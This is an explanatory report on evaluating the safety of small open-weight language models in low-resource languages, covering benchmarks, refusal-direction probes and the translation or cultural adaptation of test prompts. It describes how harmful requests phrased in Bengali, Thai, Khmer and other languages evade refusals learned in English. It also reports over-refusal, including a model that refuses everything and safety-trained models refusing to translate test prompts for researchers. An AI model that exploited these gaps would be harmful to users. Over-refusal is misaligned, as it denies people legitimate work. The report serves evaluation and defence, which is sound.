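# Safety evaluation of small open-weight language models in low-resource languages, and the harms of deploying them in non-English markets

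## What small open-weight models are, and what a safety evaluation measures

A language model generates text using its weights, or parameters, which are billions of numbers adjusted during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. People often call such models "open source", which Hall (2026), in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety*, describes as imprecise shorthand, since the developers usually don't release the training data and code.

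Small open-weight models appeal to organisations that want to offer a service in Bengali, Thai or Indonesian on a small budget. But a model may refuse a harmful request in English and comply with the same request in Bengali. This can happen because a model learns its languages in pretraining, the long first stage of learning from a large amount of text, and developers teach it to refuse or safely handle harmful requests in a later stage called safety training. Pretraining covers many languages, while safety training and the tests that follow it have relied heavily on English.

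### Why deployers choose small models

"Small" has no fixed meaning. *Multilinguality at the Edge* (Miranda, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 232 papers, sets the limit at 8 billion parameters; this report uses a rough limit of 10 billion. In practice, what matters is memory. A phone typically has 6 to 12 gigabytes, and a model with 7 billion parameters needs about 14 at the common two bytes per parameter. Deployers get around this by storing each parameter less precisely, choosing a smaller model, or running the model on a laptop or one cheap server. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B is a borderline case. It has about 20 billion parameters but activates only a few billion at a time, so it needs about as much computation as a small model, but all its parameters still have to fit in memory.

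The usual alternative is a large model in someone else's data centre, which needs a working connection for every request. Miranda and colleagues point out that the places with the most languages often have the worst connections. Of the 21 countries with more than 100 living languages, 12 have low or lower-middle incomes. In the regions they discuss, an entry-level smartphone can cost the poorest fifth of people 48% of a month's income. Privacy is another reason to run a model locally. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that users who run a model on their own devices need not send sensitive data to a third party, and that open weights let groups that could never afford to train a model adapt one to a minority language. SEA-LION, a family of models for Southeast Asia, was made in roughly this way, by continuing the pretraining of existing models on text in the region's languages.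 A regional model is one adapted like this for a particular country or region.

The models that these deployers can afford tend to be weakest in the languages they need, a problem that Miranda and colleagues put at the centre of their survey. Multilingual performance improves with model size, and several studies have found that compressing a model makes it worse in languages other than its main one.

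### Who controls a model after release

The developer releases the model's original weights, an adapter retrains the model for a market, and a deployer offers it to the public. One organisation may play more than one of these roles. For example, a company in Hangzhou might release an 8-billion-parameter model, a firm in Jakarta might retrain it on Indonesian text, and a chain of clinics might build the result into a chat service for patients.

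If the Hangzhou company ran the model on its own servers, it could watch for abuse, cut off an account, and fix a flaw for everyone at once. Because it released the weights, it can do none of this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) explains that the developer can no longer see how people use the model, and that an update helps only where downstream users choose to adopt it. Download sites can remove the old version, but copies that people have already saved keep working. In the example, a fix reaches patients only if the Jakarta firm repeats its retraining on the corrected model and the clinics then install the result.

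Tse and colleagues list fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples) among the accidental risks of open release, because it can make a model less likely to refuse harmful requests even when the data is harmless and no one intends harm. Much of the safety testing therefore falls to the deployer, the last party able to test the finished product in the users' language. The deployer can also add a guard model, a separate classifier that screens prompts or answers.

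Openness also helps with testing, because anyone can download a model and try it in Bengali without asking permission. But outsiders cannot easily find out how much people use it. Hall reports that in August 2026, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, were Chinese-built and open-weight. That ranking does not separate small models from large ones or count copies running on private machines.

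### Three kinds of scarcity

Researchers call a language low-resource when it has little digital text, safety data or evaluation relative to its use. These shortages do not always occur together. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) distinguishes scarcity of data, scarcity of evaluation, and scarcity of institutions that could supply either. Its data category includes both pretraining text and fine-tuning examples. For safety, it helps to separate the two, because a model can write fluent Thai without having seen a Thai example of a request it should refuse.

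Text is the easiest resource to count. *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) sorts languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. Languages above 1% count as high-resource, those between 0.1% and 1% as medium-resource, and those below 0.1% as low-resource. By this measure, Indonesian and Thai are medium-resource and Bengali is low-resource. Sorting by number of speakers would give a very different order. Bengali has 285 million native speakers according to Deng and colleagues, or about 230 million according to Mustafa and Wu, whereas Thailand's whole population is around 70 million. Indonesia has about 280 million people, many of whom speak Indonesian as a second language.

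Other studies draw the classes differently. *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach, 2023) classes both Bengali and Thai as mid-resource. *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) describes Bengali as low-resource only in pretraining data. Even Chinese made up just 0.13% of that data for Meta's Llama 2. An average for "low-resource languages" can therefore include Bengali in some papers but not in others.

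The amount of safety data is harder to estimate. This data consists of harmful requests with acceptable answers, or of pairs of answers with the better one marked, known as preference data. Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) reviewed 50 studies in *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* and identified the shortage of preference data in people's own languages as one cause of weak protection. Some safety data exists in Thai, one of nine languages in CultureGuard, a project that used language models to generate 386,000 training samples and native speakers to validate them. Another collection, SEALSBench, contains 266,000 prompts in nine languages for a Southeast Asian guard model. How much Bengali, Thai or Indonesian went into the safety training of a given open-weight model is often unknown. *The Language Barrier* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2024) notes that Meta did not disclose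 which languages its safety data for Llama 2 contained.

The order of the three languages changes again when they are ranked by how well evaluations cover them. Mustafa and Wu examined 37 standard test sets (benchmarks). Only 7 of the 27 safety benchmarks focused on low-resource languages, compared with 9 of the 10 that measured general ability. Yet Bengali, which has the least web text of the three, is among the languages best served by tests that native speakers wrote, including BanglaGuard and BengaliMoralBench. Indonesian has IndoSafety. Thai is not on Mustafa and Wu's list of well-served languages, though it appears in multilingual tests.

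### One evaluation from start to finish

One of those is MultiJail, which Deng and colleagues built in 2023. Its steps are still the usual ones.

An evaluation begins with a list of harms. MultiJail covers 18 safety issues. Wang and colleagues define 14 categories for their benchmark, including crimes and illegal activities, physical harm, privacy and property, and mental health. Their sample prompt for mental health is a user saying that life feels meaningless. So a "harmful prompt" in this literature is one where a bad answer could do harm, and the person typing it may be in distress rather than planning harm.

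Deng and colleagues took 315 English prompts, 15 from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and 300 from a collection by the AI company Anthropic. Native speakers translated them into nine languages, including Thai and Bengali, with instructions to preserve the meaning, and other native speakers checked a sample. Translated prompts like these keep the original setting and references. To adapt a prompt culturally, a writer reworks it around local people, laws, institutions, terms and customs.

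The researchers then sent every prompt to two of OpenAI's models, ChatGPT and GPT-4, with the randomness setting at zero. They translated the answers into English with Google Translate and had GPT-4 label each one safe, unsafe or invalid (irrelevant or not natural language). A language model used to grade answers is called a model judge. In a pilot, GPT-4's labels agreed closely with those of human evaluators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). In the main test, however, GPT-4 also graded its own answers.

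The last step is arithmetic. For ChatGPT in Bengali, the published percentages correspond to 89 unsafe answers, 200 safe ones and 26 invalid ones. The unsafe-response rate is the share of harmful prompts that a model answers unsafely:

unsafe-response rate = unsafe answers ÷ harmful prompts = 89 ÷ 315 ≈ 28%

Many papers call this the attack success rate, even when the test imitates ordinary users rather than attackers. It is measured only on harmful prompts, so a rate of 28% does not mean that 28% of all Bengali conversations produce unsafe answers.

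Shen and colleagues leave irrelevant answers out of the denominator when calculating the rate of unsafe answers. This would make little difference to ChatGPT's rate in Bengali (89 ÷ 289, or 31%), but it can raise a weak model's rate greatly. Vicuna, a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model without specific safety training, gave 74 unsafe answers, 6 safe ones and 235 invalid ones to the Bengali prompts in MultiJail. Its rate is 23% if invalid answers are counted, as Deng and colleagues do, and over 92% if they are left out, as Shen and colleagues do.

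MultiJail contains only harmful prompts, and there is an easy way to do well on those, which is to refuse everything. Catching that takes a second set of prompts and a second number, the over-refusal rate:

over-refusal rate = refusals of harmless prompts ÷ harmless prompts

Suppose a tester has 100 harmful prompts and 100 harmless prompts on similar subjects, such as a question about how to store pesticide away from children. Model A answers 8 of the harmful prompts unsafely and refuses 12 of the harmless ones. Model B refuses all 200. Model C complies with all 200, and all 100 of its answers to the harmful prompts are unsafe.

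| Model | Unsafe-response rate | Over-refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 12% |
| B | 0% | 100% |
| C | 100% | 0% |

B has a perfect score on the first rate and beats A, but it is useless. A developer who trained a model only to improve that rate would make it more like B. Results from small test sets are also uncertain. If the 100 harmful prompts are a random sample of the prompts that matter, A's 8 unsafe answers are consistent with a true rate of about 4% to 15%, so another model that scored 11% might be no worse than A.

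### The findings of 2023 and 2024

ChatGPT answered 0.63% of the MultiJail prompts unsafely in English (2 of 315), 18.10% in Thai and 28.25% in Bengali. GPT-4's rates were 0.95%, 5.08% and 12.7%, respectively. Deng and colleagues concluded that speakers of low-resource languages were about three times as likely as speakers of high-resource languages to come across harmful content by accident.

Bengali raises that average considerably. Without it, ChatGPT's low-resource average falls from 14.92% to about 8%, below the 11.32% for the medium-resource group. ChatGPT's rate in Swahili, a low-resource language, was 7.94%, the same as in Vietnamese, a high-resource one. GPT-4's results fit the pattern better.

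Wang and colleagues, also in October 2023, tested four models with 2,800 prompts in each of ten languages, including Bengali but not Thai or Indonesian. Averaged over the models, 8.0% of answers were unsafe in English and 47.0% in Bengali. Vicuna accounts for a lot of the Bengali figure, with 6.0% in English and 81.6% in Bengali. Deng and colleagues had found the reverse for a Vicuna model, with 57% in English and 23% in Bengali. The two studies used different prompts and labels. For most categories, Wang and colleagues' judge could only label an answer safe or unsafe, so garbled Bengali had to be given one of those labels. It is hard to tell how much of the contradiction each difference explains.

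In January 2024, Shen and colleagues reported that GPT-4 gave harmful answers to about 1% of malicious prompts in high-resource languages and 35% in low-resource ones. They tested none of the three languages considered here, and their rates exclude irrelevant answers. Including those answers lowers the rate for Hausa from 32% to about 24%. Yong and colleagues had also found that GPT-4 refused harmful requests far less reliably when they were translated into languages with little training text.

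ChatGPT and GPT-4 are large closed models, so these figures are only indirect evidence about small open ones. Deng and colleagues also tested SeaLLM-v2, a 7-billion-parameter open-weight model for Southeast Asian languages. It gave unsafe answers to 4.44% of the prompts in Thai, slightly fewer than GPT-4, and to 26.03% in Bengali, a language its makers had not trained it for.

Later measurements have often found much smaller gaps between languages. Mustafa and Wu cite S-Eval, a 2025 benchmark on which safety scores ranged from 55.85% in Chinese to 46.15% in Swahili. Both scores are poor, and they differ by less than ten points. Results for current open models vary more. Some refuse almost every harmful prompt in dozens of languages, while others fail several times as often outside English as in English.

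## Why refusals learned in English can fail in another language

Suppose someone asks a model in Bengali how to sell *yaba*, pills of methamphetamine and caffeine, without getting caught. To refuse, the model must have seen enough Bengali in pretraining to understand the question. Its internal representation of the question must resemble those of other harmful requests closely enough to trigger a refusal, and it must then write one that a Bengali speaker can follow. Lemofouet and colleagues attribute failures in this process to uneven pretraining, safety representations that transfer poorly between languages, and a shortage of preference data. The remedy depends on which step fails. A model that cannot read Bengali needs more Bengali text, but a small adjustment may be enough for one that reads it well and still fails to refuse.

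### Reading the request

A model first splits text into tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. A common English word is often a single token, but an Amharic word tends to break into several, and the model has seen less text from which to learn what they mean together. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) gives examples of what can follow. Mistral-7B responded to an Amharic request for antidepressants with strings that are not Amharic words. Qwen2.5-7B answered a question in Twi, a language of Ghana, with an apology in French and a guess that the question was in Wolof.

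Fluent text can also hide a model's failure to understand a request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) tested whether models could summarise, in English, the harmful goal of a request. Four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters identified the goal 99.2% of the time when the request was in English, but only between 10.0% and 48.4% of the time in four lower-resource languages. The task probably understates comprehension somewhat, since a model has to translate as well as understand. Still, when a model misses the harmful goal, it has no sound basis for refusing the request.

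### Measuring a refusal signal

A language model passes each token of a prompt through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-3.1-8B, 28 in Qwen2.5-7B). At every layer the token has a hidden state, a list of several thousand numbers that can be pictured as a point in space. Harmful and harmless English prompts fall in different regions of this space. Researchers call the arrow from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful one the refusal direction, because pushing a hidden state along it makes the model more likely to refuse. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) argues that this direction is shared across the languages in which a model already refuses reliably.

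Oppong and colleagues built a dataset called LoDNA to find out whether the same holds in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. They started from Do-Not-Answer, a set of English questions that a model should decline. Native speakers corrected Google's translations of these questions, then wrote a second, localised version of each that was closer to how people in their communities would ask it. The researchers gave the prompts to Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B and recorded the hidden state of each prompt's last token at layer 16, before the model had written anything. For Twi, the calculation is:

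English direction = average harmful English prompt − average harmless English prompt

Twi direction = average harmful Twi prompt − average harmless Twi prompt

retained signal = (Twi direction · English direction) ÷ (English direction · English direction)

The dot means multiplying two lists number by number and adding up the products. For Llama in Twi, the result is 0.84 ÷ 14.42, or about 6%. Going from harmless to harmful prompts in Twi moves the hidden state only 6% as far along the English refusal direction as it does in English. A negative value means that it moves the wrong way. The results for the literal translations were:

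| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 3.7% | −0.6% | 2.1% | −7.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.8% | −1.6% | −7.4% | 27.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6% | 1.0% | −1.2% | −1.1% |

Eleven of the twelve pairs keep less than 10% of the English signal, and six are negative. The exception is Swahili in Llama, and native speakers also judged Llama's refusals to be comparatively better in Swahili. The localised prompts gave similar results, with 27.7% for that pair and less than 10% for all the others.

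Oppong and colleagues also compared the literal and localised directions within each language. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was between 0.95 and 0.996. The researchers take this closeness, together with the weak English signal, to suggest that the models encode the harmful concepts but do not link them to refusal.

That conclusion goes beyond what was measured. The similarity is between two sets of Twi prompts, so it does not show whether the model represents a Twi prompt the same way as its English original. Both directions also start from the same average of harmless Twi prompts, so anything that sets the test questions apart from those prompts, such as subject or length, will make the directions more similar. The harmless prompts came from other datasets (for Twi, a collection of parallel English and Twi text), so the directions probably mix harmfulness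 with ordinary differences between datasets.

Oppong and colleagues acknowledge a more basic limit. A correlational probe records hidden states without changing them, so it can show that a weak signal and missing refusals occur together, but not that one causes the other. The model might use a different direction to refuse in Swahili, or fragmented tokens might distort both the signal and the answer.

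Oppong and colleagues' main example of a model understanding a harmful request but not refusing it is also weak. Asked in Swahili to find a buyer for stolen goods, Mistral agreed to help. They write in their discussion that the model clearly understood the request, but the note printed beside the answer describes its understanding as limited.

### Recognising harm without refusing it

To establish cause, researchers have to change the signal and see how the answers change. Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) did this in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, using Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B in 23 languages. Averaged over the three models, the refusal rate for harmful prompts was 87.9% in ten high-resource languages, 78.9% in seven medium-resource ones, including Thai, and 43.9% in six low-resource ones, including Swahili, Amharic and Khmer. Between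 the high- and low-resource languages, Gemma's rate fell least, from 94.5% to 70.3%, while Qwen's fell from 85.6% to 28.8%. The models refused only 9.8% of harmless prompts in the low-resource languages.

Aziz and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages combined and scored every prompt by how far along it lay. The scores of harmful and harmless prompts overlapped only partly in Khmer, which suggests that the models could still distinguish the two to some extent. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt outscored a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But harmful prompts scored lower in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones.

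In a hypothetical example, a model refuses any prompt that scores above 10. In English, harmful prompts score about 14 and harmless ones about 4, so the model refuses only the harmful ones. In Khmer, harmful prompts score about 8 and harmless ones about 1, so the model answers both, even though the scores still clearly separate the two groups.

The researchers then strengthened the signal by adding the direction to the model's hidden states as it ran. This restored refusals in many low-resource settings, but they had to add more of it than in high-resource languages, as one would expect if the signal had been present but too weak. This is much better evidence than LoDNA provides that a model can recognize a harmful request without refusing it. It does not cover every case, since the model still did not refuse some prompts.

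The direction may also partly reflect the style of the prompts, because the harmful and harmless ones were translated from different English collections. However, a classifier built on the same signal still worked on two other test sets, MultiJail and IndoSafety. Its best balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on harmful and on harmless prompts) was 93% on MultiJail and 90% on IndoSafety in Gemma, but only 77% and 71% in Llama.

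Aziz and colleagues could read harmfulness easily where LoDNA found almost none of the English signal, partly because the two measures differ. LoDNA's retained signal is a distance relative to English, whereas Aziz and colleagues' test only needs harmful prompts to score above harmless ones in the same language, and a small shift can be enough for that. This difference cannot explain LoDNA's negative values. For Amharic in Llama, LoDNA found harmful prompts on the wrong side of harmless ones, while Aziz and colleagues found them well separated in the right order. The studies used different layers and slightly different directions, but the choice of harmless prompts seems a likelier cause. Aziz and colleagues used translations of the same prompts in every language, which makes their comparison the fairer of the two.

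Their conclusion may not extend to the least-resourced languages. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, studied Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik in Qwen2.5-14B, a model somewhat above the size limit used here. The English signal worked almost as well in Belarusian, a close relative of Russian, as in English. In Bashkir and Tajik, the model's representations of harmful and harmless prompts were poorly separated, and strengthening the English signal restored only some refusals. So in some languages the model may not distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. Neither Ivanova nor Oppong and colleagues studied Bengali, and it was not among the 23 languages in Aziz and colleagues' main experiment, so where it falls between Thai and Tajik is a guess.

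Even with a strong internal signal, a model still has to produce the words of a refusal. Safety training in English teaches it to open with phrases like "I'm sorry", but a Swahili refusal might start with "Samahani". Oppong and colleagues calculated how likely their models were to begin an answer with any of a list of standard refusals in English or the user's language. The average probability was about 1%. This is a rough measure, because it misses refusals in other words or in an unexpected language, and a model that produces garbled text will score low however strong its internal signal was.

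### Words missing from the safety data

Models learn to refuse from examples. A model whose safety training covers methamphetamine but never mentions *yaba* can still refuse a question about *yaba* if it learned in pretraining that the two are nearly the same thing. The less Bengali text the pretraining data contains, the less likely the model is to have learned this.

*Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (Islam, Lia and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the BanglaSafe benchmark, searched twelve open English safety corpora, containing 80,587 prompts, for 20 terms tied to harms in Bangladesh. Of the 240 combinations of corpus and term, 239 had no matches. The only match was "dowry", in a prompt unrelated to Bangladesh. "Methamphetamine" appeared 290 times, but *yaba* never did. "Money laundering" appeared 177 times, but there was no mention of bKash, a mobile payment service that fraudsters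 often target. Bangladesh was mentioned twice and India 85 times.

The absence is limited evidence about training, because ten of the twelve corpora are test sets, which developers would not normally train on. The other two, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, do contain preference data for training, and they account for 52,352 of the prompts. Developers' private safety data may also differ from these public collections, and retraining a model to adapt it can weaken its refusals whatever the original data contained.

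Islam and colleagues attribute the failures to this gap in coverage in their conclusion, but acknowledge in their limitations that the search does not establish cause. Their results also suggest that missing vocabulary is only a partial explanation, since formal and colloquial Bengali prompts used the same missing terms but had unsafe-response rates that differed by 17 percentage points. A direct test would be to train two copies of a model, one with examples containing the Bengali terms and one without, and compare their refusals.

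### Separating the causes with an item response model

Hidden states are available only to someone who has the weights. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the causes using only the models' answers. They used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates students' abilities and the difficulty of exam questions from right and wrong answers. Here the students are models, the exam questions are harmful prompts, and a safe answer counts as correct. The researchers used the MultiJail prompts in all ten languages and collected ten answers to each from every model configuration, about 1.9 million in all.

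Their formula for the probability of a safe answer is:

P(safe) = σ(α × [(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)]), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ)

The function σ turns any number into a probability, with 0 becoming 50%. Four of the quantities carry most of the explanation:

- θ is the model's general robustness, its tendency to answer safely.
- β is the hardness of the prompt in English.
- γ is the difficulty that a language adds to every prompt.
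- τ is the extra difficulty of one particular prompt in one particular language.

Of the remaining two parameters, δ adjusts a model's robustness for each language, and α sets how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. In English, γ, τ and δ are all zero.

As an invented example, take a model with θ = 1.3 and a prompt with β = 0.3 and α = 2.7, the average value of α in the study. In English the bracket comes to 1.0, and the probability of a safe answer is σ(2.7), or 94%. The same prompt in Bengali might go like this:

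| What changes in Bengali | Value in the bracket | P(safe) |
|---|---|---|
| The language adds difficulty (γ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 90% |
| This prompt is also unusually hard in Bengali (τ = 0.5) | 0.3 | 69% |
| The model is also less robust in Bengali (δ = −0.3) | 0.0 | 50% |

An ordinary evaluation would show only that unsafe answers rose from 6% to 50%. The item response model splits that rise into parts. In this example, most of it comes from the prompt and the language model rather than from a difficulty that all Bengali prompts share.

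Separating γ from τ requires assuming that some prompts are about equally hard in every language. If every Bengali prompt were harder by the same amount, either γ or τ could explain it, and the answers would look identical. Zhang and colleagues therefore picked 40 prompts that seemed about equally hard in all languages and used them as fixed points. In simulations modelled on their data, between 2.5% and 27% of the prompts picked this way actually differed in difficulty across languages, depending on how common such prompts were overall.

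The method is good at finding individual prompts with unusual results. One of the largest values of τ was 8.2, for a prompt whose English version asks how to hot-wire a car and whose Bengali version asks how to warm one up. Models that answered the Bengali version were marked unsafe, although their refusal training had not failed. Such translation errors explain some extreme cases, but translation quality accounted for only about 1% of the variation in τ overall. Outside the fixed set, 44% of prompts were harder in Javanese than in English, as were 34% in Swahili and between 17% and 27% in each of the other seven languages, which include Bengali and Thai.

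### When English is the weaker language

Zhang and colleagues also found that 22 of their 61 model configurations gave more unsafe answers in English than in any other language tested, which the causal chain would not predict. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok models, all four of DeepSeek's and two of Anthropic's five. Across the Grok configurations, the unsafe-response rate was 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali.

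Poor comprehension could produce this pattern, since a model that doesn't understand a Bengali request may give a harmless answer by accident. The researchers checked this for Grok and classed only 2.2% of its answers as failures to understand. Removing those answers changed the rates by less than one percentage point. They also read 300 prompts and answers from the configurations that did worst in English, and found detailed help in English but short refusals in low-resource languages.

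The figure of 22 overstates how common the reversal is, because the 61 configurations are 16 models run at up to four randomness settings. At one setting per model, six of the 16 did worst in English. DeepSeek's overall unsafe-response rate was only about 3%, so its reversal involves few answers. When the researchers repeated the study on Wang and colleagues' benchmark, 22 of 53 configurations did worst in English, but the group had gained eight GPT configurations and lost eight Grok ones. The reversal seems real, although which models show it depends partly on the prompts.

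Zhang and colleagues tested only models that they class as closed, so their count is weak evidence of how common the reversal is among small open-weight models. All three small models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused far less often in low-resource languages. Qwen3-8B is a counterexample. In BanglaSafe, it gave fully or partly harmful answers to 87.9% of direct English prompts and 77.0% of formal Bengali ones. A model that rarely refuses in English can't refuse much less often in Bengali, so a deployer who looked only at the gap between the two languages could mistake it for a safe choice.

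## How test prompts are made: translation, cultural adaptation and native writing

To test how a model handles harmful requests in Indonesian, a tester can translate English prompts, adapt them to life in Indonesia, or ask Indonesians to write new ones. This choice can change a model's unsafe-response rate by ten percentage points or more, and studies disagree about which method produces the higher rate.

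A harmless question shows how the methods differ. Suppose an American test set contains "I lost my Social Security card. How do I get a new one?" The Indonesian prompts might look like this, shown here in English:

| Method | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Translation | I lost my Social Security card. How do I get a new one? |
| Cultural adaptation | I lost my KTP and I need my NIK. How do I get a new card? |
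| Native writing | An online lender wants a photo of me holding my KTP. Is it safe to send one? |

The NIK is Indonesia's national identity number, and the KTP is the identity card that carries it. Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues (2025) replaced "social security number" with "NIK" when they adapted English prompts for *IndoSafety*. Swapping that term alone would not be enough here, because Indonesians call the card a KTP, not a "NIK card". The writer of the native question started from a local problem rather than from an American prompt.

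### Translation

Machine translation is fast and cheap, so most of the time and money goes into checking the results. Azmi and colleagues used Google's translation service to translate two English prompt collections into Indonesian, then scored a sample of 100 prompts for accuracy, fluency and cultural relevance. One collection read badly and the other still had too many foreign references, so a native speaker edited the prompts by hand.

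Ning, Gu and colleagues (2025) measured error rates while building *LinguaSafe*, a benchmark in 12 languages. When a language model translated English prompts without further checks, 71% of the Bengali translations and 36% of the Malay ones contained errors. These rates fell to 12% and 3% after a model assessed and revised the translations and people made further corrections. Some of the errors may have been failures to localise, because the researchers wanted prompts that were localised as well as translated.

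If a translation loses the harmful part of a request, the model's harmless answer can make the model seem safer or less safe than it is, as with the Bengali prompt about warming up a car.

Language models with strong safety training are also hard to use for translating test prompts, because they often refuse to translate harmful ones (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, *How I Aligned Your Model*, 2026).

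### Cultural adaptation

An adapter working by hand replaces whatever ties a translated prompt to another country. Azmi and colleagues changed pounds to kilograms, the name DeShawn to Slamet, and "Africans" to "Papuans". A common safeguard is to translate the adapted prompt back into English and compare its intent with the original's.

The typical error in cultural adaptation is a replacement that isn't equivalent to the original. Kilograms can replace pounds without changing a request, but Papuans and Africans have different histories and face different prejudices, so a prompt about one group may be more inflammatory than the same prompt about the other.

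Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) automated much of this work in *CAGE* with a Semantic Mold, a version of the prompt that has slots in place of specific content. For example, a request for an article insulting a particular group in New York becomes a request for an article insulting [Target] in [Location]. People who know the country collect news stories, laws and posts from online communities, which a language model uses to fill the slots. Experts then review the results. The method is faster than rewriting every prompt by hand, but each new country still needs its own experts, and the collected material goes out of date.

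### Native writing

Native writing starts with a list of local harms. For IndoSafety, Azmi and colleagues took an English taxonomy and added a category for Indonesian sensitivities, such as religious insults, disputed history and supernatural claims. They wrote 15 to 25 prompts for each kind of harm, 321 in all.

That set is small, so the researchers used the open-weight model QwQ-32B to write more prompts in the same style, and people checked every result. The model drafted about 70% of the final 1,042 "native" prompts. The researchers had also considered GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, but those models' safety filters blocked the sensitive content.

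Many benchmarks mix these methods. In *ThaiSafetyBench* (2026), 48.1% of the prompts are translations from Do-Not-Answer, 19.2% come from an existing Thai set and 32.7% are new. An average over the whole benchmark therefore combines prompts about Thailand with prompts whose only connection to Thailand is the language. Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues argue in *SEA-SafeguardBench* that tests for Southeast Asia need natively written prompts, because machine-translated ones miss local norms and kinds of harm.

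Testers can also question a model live. *Red Teaming for Trust* describes an exercise in late 2024 in which 54 people from nine Asia-Pacific countries looked for failures specific to their languages and cultures. Testers working live can follow up on a suspicious answer, but their exercise is hard to repeat exactly on another model.

Collecting text that people have already posted online is cheaper than commissioning new text. Ning and colleagues did this for part of LinguaSafe and used two guard models to pick out the harmful material. A guard model that doesn't recognise a local slur may discard the posts containing it, even though native collection is meant to supply such posts.

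Native prompts also depend on their writers' views of what is harmful. IndoSafety requires a model to refuse to advocate regional separatism, a standard that some Indonesians would dispute.

### A paired test in four Asian languages

Choi, Lim and Kim (2026) compared translation and adaptation in *Culturally-Adapted Red-Teaming Across East and Southeast Asian Contexts*. They took English prompts from several established test sets and made two versions of each in Korean, Japanese, Thai and Khmer: a direct translation and an adaptation produced with the Semantic Mold method. This gave 500 matched pairs per language across 12 categories of harm. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote both versions, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 judged the answers.

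The unsafe-response rates below are percentages, with the rate for translated prompts before each arrow and the rate for adapted prompts after it. Gemma-3-12B is slightly above the size limit used here.

| Model | Korean | Japanese | Thai | Khmer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49.0 → 51.8 | 37.6 → 44.7 | 38.5 → 49.3 | 59.8 → 65.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 22.2 → 30.6 | 17.8 → 23.0 | 24.4 → 33.5 | 62.7 → 69.6 |
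| EXAONE-3.5-7.8B | 25.4 → 35.8 | 35.4 → 46.4 | 58.9 → 68.2 | 68.2 → 70.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 19.6 → 34.4 | 12.8 → 21.0 | 22.0 → 40.2 | 15.6 → 34.2 |

Adaptation raised the rate in all 16 pairs of model and language, by 9.3 percentage points on average. It also changed which model looked safest. In both Thai and Korean, Gemma had a lower rate than Qwen with translated prompts but a higher rate with adapted ones, so a deployer choosing between the two could pick a different model depending on which prompts the test used.

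Adaptation raised the average rate across the four models in 44 of 48 combinations of harm category and language. The largest increases were in Khmer, for bias and hate (24.4 points) and security threats (23.8). The clearest exception was false information in Korean, where adaptation lowered the rate by 15.5 points. Some of the increases, such as one of 0.6 points, are too small to mean much, because each category has only about 42 prompts per language if they are spread evenly. The consistency across all 16 pairs of model and language is more convincing, although the pairs aren't independent because the models answered the same prompts.

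It is less clear that culture caused the increase. GPT-4.1 also rated the prompts themselves, and it rated the adapted ones as more plausible and a better fit for their categories, as well as more local. The Japanese prompts for toxic language scored only 0.56 out of 5 for category fit when translated, compared with 4.25 when adapted. Many of the translations apparently weren't clear requests for toxic language, so they could hardly test whether a model would produce it.

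Poor category fit can't explain the whole increase, though. In Thai, average category fit barely changed (from 4.17 to 4.31), yet the unsafe-response rate rose more than in any other language. Plausibility scores did increase, from 3.08 to 4.26. In Korean and Khmer, both scores rose by only about half a point, but the unsafe-response rates rose by 9.1 and 8.5 percentage points.

The experiment lacks a third version of each prompt, rewritten in Thai with the same amount of new detail but an American setting. Without that version, the experiment can't separate the effect of Thai content from the effect of a more specific and better-written request.

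### MSafeTemp's templates

Neuwinger and colleagues built MSafeTemp to cover far more languages than experts could adapt by hand. They expanded 200 English requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, into 216,486 prompts in 60 languages. They also expanded 2,500 prompts from another collection, WildGuardMix, into about 1.8 million in 44 languages, mainly for training.

The method relies on the fact that a harmful request often becomes harmless when a word or two is missing. An invented example in Bengali might go like this:

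1. A language model replaces the harmful phrase in an English prompt with a labelled blank, giving "Where can I buy <illicit_substance> late at night?"
2. It translates the frame around the blank into Bengali. Since the frame contains nothing harmful, the model is less likely to refuse.
3. It fills the blank with a generic harmful term, such as methamphetamine.
4. Where a local term fits, it makes another version with that term, such as *yaba*.
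5. It makes a harmless version as well, such as one about throat sweets.

Other models check the output at each stage. Researchers can measure over-refusal with the harmless versions, which have almost the same wording as the harmful prompts.

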